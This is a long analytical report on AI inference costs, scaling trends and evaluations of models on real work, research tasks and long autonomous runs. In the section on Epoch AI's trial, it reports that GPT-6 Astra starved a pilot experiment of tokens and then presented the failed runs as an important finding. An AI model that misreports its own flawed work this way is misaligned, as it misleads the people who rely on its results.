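Redwood Research's distinction between larger tasks and higher spending relative to a person's cost comes from Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 reply to Ord. The next example assumes a person who costs $100 an hour.

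| Model and task | Length for a person | Model's cost | Person's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| New model on a larger task | 10 hours | $50 | $1,000 | 5% |
| New model on a harder one-hour task | 1 hour | $50 | $100 | 50% |

Cost per task has risen tenfold in both of the new model's rows. On the larger task, the model is still as cheap relative to a person as before, and developers could repeat the step many times. On the harder one-hour task, the model has lost most of its price advantage, and another tenfold increase would make it cost five times as much as the person.

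Greenblatt expects that a given model can at first complete longer tasks in proportion to its budget, much as a person can, but that its returns diminish beyond some task length. In his account, a better model stays in the proportional range for longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which developers probably did learn to spend far more relative to a person's cost. The charts in his post illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether spending per task doubles faster than task length.

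#### What tasks have cost

Data from METR's tasks mostly support Greenblatt's view. The longer tasks that models completed did not cost more relative to what a person would be paid for them. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate also grew about as fast when spending was capped at a fixed fraction of human cost as without a cap. AISI's finding that the tokens needed rise no faster than human working time is consistent with this. However, both results describe successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on the long tasks that are cheap.

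Models appear to cost much more per hour of human work on tasks near the limit of their ability. Ord calculated from METR's charts that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per hour, more than a software engineer would, and failed half of the tasks. Some of these figures may be too high, because certain models don't submit their answer until the budget is nearly used up.

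These results are compatible because a model costs little to run on tasks well within its range and a great deal on the longest tasks it can manage. Greenblatt's argument holds only if each new model makes last year's expensive tasks cheap.

Computer-use agents can still cost more than human labor. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $351 per completed workflow on OSWorld 2.0. A person paid $50 an hour would cost about $80 for a workflow of median length, and the workflows the agent completed were probably shorter than the median.

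gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed result falls by a factor of five to ten each year, based on results from FrontierMath. The article is a second-hand summary of a reply to Ord by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain. Tokens have become cheaper, and newer models need fewer of them for the same score. If the same rate held for screen work, which nobody has shown, the $351 workflow would cost $35 to $70 after one year.

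When spending per run is held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improve at about half the usual rate, so about half of the measured progress is associated with higher spending. This is close to Ho and Berg's even split, but it includes every reason the best models have become more expensive to run, not only longer thinking. Last year's level of ability is much cheaper this year, but a user who always wants the best model may pay as much as before or more.

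### A forecast that reasoning training would run out of room

Reinforcement learning may itself have been unusually easy to scale at first. In May 2025 Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train o3's reasoning as it had used for o1's four months earlier. That pace was possible because the amounts were still small. DeepSeek-AI had used an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations for R1's reinforcement learning, about a fifth of what it had used for pre-training. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

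If computation for reasoning grew tenfold every four months, a developer starting from R1's level would reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within about a year, and thought that progress in reasoning models might then slow. It also said that progress could stay fast if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains, or stop sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems.

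The slowdown in capability had not appeared by mid-2026. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, the best score on the Capabilities Index rose about 12 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose about 15 points a year.

It is harder to tell whether the computation stopped growing so fast, because the leading companies do not publish the figures. A commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong discussion, judged that reasoning training had nearly caught up with pre-training by the time of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The commenter thought this was a one-time boost that would put the long-run trend less than a year ahead. If so, something else has kept progress going since then.

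The forecast also assumed that leading models would keep using more and more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that led the field, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. Developers that improve this quickly at a modest scale have not yet had to wait for larger data centres.

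### Pre-training moves again

Through 2025, people commonly argued that pre-training had stalled and that thinking time had taken over. Ord began his October analysis from that premise. The record Pachocki published in November 2026 supports it for one company over a limited period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pre-training hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning.

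The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain date the start of the sevenfold acceleration to February 2026. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so it did not cause the measured acceleration. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to that of a choice among about 2.5 equally likely next tokens. That number of tokens falls by 2% a year at the old rate of improvement and by 14% at the new one.

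More computation alone is unlikely to have caused the change. Under the 2020 scaling law, a year's fall at the new rate would take roughly 40 times the compute, while Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. This calculation is crude because the law was based on small models and different text, but the mismatch is large. The mismatch fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI released a backlog of work all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its March model as two years of research coming to fruition together.

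Better data may be an important part of that work. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and fairly easy tests, so the proportions could differ at the frontier.

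Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI tests on a small sample of its own code, and adding more code to the training data would lower the loss on that sample by more than it improved the model generally. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot easily explain a bend in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

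Other companies' accounts make a pure artefact less likely. Kaplan published a curve for Anthropic in December that also shows falling loss. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. The news site Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment for Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score. That also suggests that greater scale still helps, although the compute could have gone into reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

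At OpenAI, longer thinking produced most of the progress for about two years while pre-training barely improved, and since early 2026 the two have advanced together. Because the pre-training gains resumed late, they don't reduce the earlier contribution of reasoning. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same pre-training loss as GPT-4.5 by Mowshowitz's reading, but it scored 21 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The largest falls in loss came with later models, and the index figures run only to August, before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't yet show how much those falls contributed to progress.

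It is also unsettled whether further gains from reinforcement learning and thinking need better base models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they give no measurements. A developer could test this by applying the same reinforcement learning, with the same token budgets, to base models from before and after February 2026. A larger gain for the newer base model would mean that longer thinking multiplies the value of pre-training.

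## Evidence from real work and research

Trend analyses measure how fast scores are rising, but not whether a model's work is good enough for an employer to use. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in the organisation's account of the test. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. One of these, Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

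### Eleven tasks at a research institute

An October round with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and four other models illustrates what the standard involves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

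Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. At 65%, someone has to find and fix the faults, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier ones.

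The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Yang's study of reinforcement learning also had to separate unfinished answers from wrong ones. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer drew a simple chart.

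The graph was a poor design regardless of how the model drew it, and the experiment went wrong because of a bad decision and a worse interpretation. Neither was a failure to operate a computer, so the trial is much better evidence about judgement than about screen control.

Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few to measure reliability, and a single organisation set the standard. The choice of tasks also hides some progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop tasks once a model can do them, they will keep finding that no model can do the rest. In February, AI failed every task that Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave it when he tried to hand over his own job.

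The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that someone paid for. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the agent's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was launched. The newer models also had better harnesses, which probably account for part of the increase. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the rate as 16.1% and says the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each.

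Many of these projects involve architecture, video or three-dimensional design, which people usually do in graphical programs, so screen control could matter more here than at Epoch AI. But an automation rate doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't operate the program from one that operated it well but produced a poor design. In a comment under Hong and colleagues' article, a reader quotes a breakdown of failures on the index in which 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. If those figures are right, poor quality was the most common problem.

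Scores depend heavily on how testers choose and grade the work. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 19.3% on *GDPx*, a set of 206 tasks from the analysis company SemiAnalysis, while its predecessor scored 65% at Epoch AI. These results are compatible because SemiAnalysis set out to collect extremely difficult problems, whereas Epoch AI used its own regular work and gave credit for each requirement. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose 11 fields in which the strongest models should be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Legal and financial tasks in GDPx get no partial credit by default. Some models' safety filters also blocked work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

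### Research tasks that OpenAI gives its agents

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI published figures on tasks that its own researchers had given to agents. It estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was lowest for writing the code that serves models to users (25%) and highest for monitoring training runs (79%). The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

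Unlike benchmark tasks, these are tasks that somebody needed done, but the researchers chose which ones to delegate. Their choices can distort the trend in either direction. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even when the agents haven't improved. For example, if there were only two kinds of task, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%, raising the share of the easier kind from 10% to 39% would increase the overall rate from 30% to 46%. But if researchers come to trust agents more and give them harder work, the success rate understates the improvement.

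A change in the mix of work cannot explain the whole increase, though. If 25% was the lowest rate for any type of work in October, and agents had done as well at each type in March as they did in October, the March average could not have been below 25%. It was 23%, so agents must have improved at something, unless the tasks within each type had become easier. The two-point gap is a weak lower limit on the improvement, because it could be within the error of an estimate. It is much more likely that better models account for a good deal of the rise, given how far they improved on other tests between March and October.

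OpenAI sells the product it is measuring, so it has an interest in reporting progress and heavy use. Its interests are mixed, however. In September, on the same weekend that OpenAI published an earlier account of how AI speeds up its research, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Some of the November figures are also unflattering, since more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still needed help or failed. The more serious limitation is that outsiders can't inspect the tasks or judge for themselves which ones were completed.

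The spending figure is good evidence that OpenAI's staff find agents useful, but it measures input, so it can't be converted into a rate of scientific progress. Over 240 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $576,000 for each researcher, although OpenAI pays the cost of running its models rather than the list price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. But researchers who do not see a bill will use AI for tasks of little value, and may run several agents on the same problem.

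This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because between March and October OpenAI also released stronger models and changed its harness, and its researchers gained months of practice in delegating. To separate these influences, OpenAI could give October's tasks to March's model with October's token budget. The older model would probably complete some of them, and the difference between its score and 46% would better measure what the newer model added.

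### Long runs as case reports

A few very long runs, like case reports in medicine, show that something can happen but not how often it does.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original, and its version must produce exactly the same output on tests, including some the model never sees. *MirrorCode* describes the best-known success, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this. The model's work took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing dates.

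At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so the model cost $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work. Ord's figure for GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks was about $13. This supports Greenblatt's argument that a much larger task need not cost more relative to paying a person, but the evidence is one successful run on a task that suited the model. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Long runs also often fail. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

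Most attempts in the original experiments had a limit of a billion tokens, and the current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. A model that writes 65 tokens a second, the speed given earlier for Claude Fable 5, produces about 39 million tokens in a week, less than half a percent of ten billion. Unless many copies are writing at once, the rest is rereading, as in AISI's runs. A billion-token run is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can keep working over thousands of steps than that it reasoned for a billion tokens.

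Success on MirrorCode may also not carry over fully to other work. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in pre-training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that models rebuilt some that the screen did not flag and failed on others that it did, so memory was probably not the main cause of success. More important, the original program shows exactly what the new one should do. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* quotes the researchers' caveat that it acts as a "highly detailed, precise specification". In the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a commenter writing as a member of METR concedes that they did not represent the tasks in METR's existing test suite as well as hoped.

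#### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has produced the most impressive cases. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. OpenAI's models have also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version by 12 November, but that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

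Anthropic says its machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model had a rough outline of an existing proof to work from.

| Run | Published measure of effort | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| gotree (MirrorCode) | 14 hours, $251 | 2,001 tests |
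| One of the largest MirrorCode programs | 19 days, $2,600 | Tests against the original program |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 30 hours | Proof checker |
| Local smoothing conjecture | Proof on 18 October, Lean version a day later | Lean |
| Yang–Mills proof | 1,147 written pages | Lean, then appointed physicists |

None of these figures measures the amount of thinking. Elapsed time depends on how many copies of a model work in parallel and how fast the machines are, and one day of translation into Lean doesn't show how long it took to find the proof. A reported success also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. If a company tries 200 open problems and solves one, its account of that one will look the same as if it had tried only that problem. OpenAI acknowledged this about an earlier collection of scientific work with GPT-5, which it called "curated illustrations" and not a systematic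 sample. It added that the model could invent plausible proofs and follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrected it.

Even a full record of the tokens used would not show whether a success came from the model or from its thinking time. One proof shows only that the new model has some chance of solving the problem with a large budget. To measure the effect of thinking time, a researcher would also need the new model's chance with a small budget, and to measure the effect of the model, the old model's chance with a large budget. The success may also have required both the new model and the large budget, in which case these comparisons could not divide the credit between them.

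The developers of the MirrorCode benchmark provide part of this comparison. They estimate, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. If that estimate assumes the same budgets, the difference between 30% and 56% came from better models, including anything they learned in training about using a long run. This agrees with AISI's finding that a tenfold increase in budget does not make an older model match a newer one.

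### What people ask browser agents to do

Much less is known about everyday use of screen agents. The largest study comes from Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Yonack and colleagues analysed hundreds of millions of anonymous interactions with Comet and its built-in agent. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional tasks 30% and education 16%. Two broad topics, productivity and learning, accounted for 57% of requests. The two largest narrower categories, coursework and shopping for goods, together made up 22%.

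The data cover the early users of a single product, who were more likely than others to work in technology, finance or academia. The researchers counted requests, not successful results. A browser agent can also read a page's code, so not all of this use depended on screenshots and clicks. Still, the mix of tasks is quite different from the workflows on OSWorld 2.0. Buying something or working through an online course consists mostly of short steps that the user can watch and correct, so an agent that fails at a long expense claim may be adequate for such tasks.

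Developers advertise more office work. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars, and install and test software. This list shows what OpenAI thinks its model can do, but not whether customers delegate this work to it. General surveys of AI use don't show this either. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but most people can use AI every day without letting it control a computer.

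OpenAI's agents write code, monitor training and run experiments, so most of the heavy professional use in this evidence probably goes through the command line. This leaves the current value of screen control in paid work uncertain. It could be small because screen agents are still slow and unreliable, or because the people who use agents most have work that suits commands. Companies with old software and no programmers might benefit more from screen control, but they are slower to adopt new tools and less likely to appear in a study of early users.

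### Why benchmarks and real work diverge

With a large budget, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 14 hours on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's researchers, using models at least as recent, got 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two kinds of work differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Weak feedback, hidden context and unreliability over long tasks could each help explain it.

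If weak feedback were the main cause, models would do well wherever a program can check the result, even on very long tasks. The long runs fit this prediction, since a model rebuilding gotree can compare its output with the original's thousands of times, and Lean immediately rejects an invalid step. Epoch AI's research tasks have no such check. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment gave no sign that the token budget was wrong, and the empty answers looked like data.

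In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved serving code, even though code is easier to test than most work. Tests of code may miss important properties, such as whether it stays fast under heavy use or works with other systems. In AISI's controlled tests, feedback on whether an answer was right clearly helped on only two of five benchmarks. Feedback helps most when it includes what went wrong, and an agent that learns only that its work failed still has to work out why. Even in mathematics, where Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the definitions, a person has to confirm that the definitions capture the original problem. This may be why OpenAI asked physicists to examine the Yang–Mills result.

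Hidden context is what colleagues know but don't write down. Benchmarks remove most of it, because a fair task must contain everything needed to solve it. In a February report on tests that imitate paid work, Epoch AI concluded that the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation. Hidden context might matter more for serving code than for monitoring, since serving code has to fit a large system shaped by years of decisions. A request to watch a training run and report anything unusual is easier to explain in full.

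But supplying the context does not always help. Epoch AI gave the models what it gives a new employee, and Fable 5.1 still failed to infer from the designers' earlier graphics how much information to leave out. An experienced designer could have told it to show one comparison per chart. If the model had then produced a good graph, what it lacked would have been an explicit rule. In the redshift exercise described earlier, an agent that had the full protocol matched the reference score every time. The same experiment on office work would take little effort. Researchers could write down the rules that staff apply without thinking, add them to the instructions, and measure how much of the missing 35% the models recover.

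Unreliability over long tasks is the easiest explanation to overstate. The model got Epoch AI's graph wrong, though it was a short job for a designer, while gotree, which was weeks of work, came out nearly perfect. A game is a better test, because its length can stay about the same while its difficulty changes. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game with a very large number of possible decision sequences, a model has to click on the right things and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic setting and 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Astra can evidently play to the end of a game, but at the hardest setting it makes too many slightly weak choices to survive.

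Like the hard setting, real work has to satisfy many requirements at once. A system can therefore score a respectable average across requirements but finish very little work, as with the checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0. If a report had 20 independent requirements, a writer who met each one 98% of the time would produce a fully acceptable report 67% of the time. At 65% per requirement, that would fall to about once in 5,500 reports.

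Simulated workdays are long, their instructions change, and nobody repeats the rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its nine-hour days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. A simulation has fewer surprises than an office. If Claude Fable 5.2's failures were independent, it would complete five simulated days in a row about 16% of the time.
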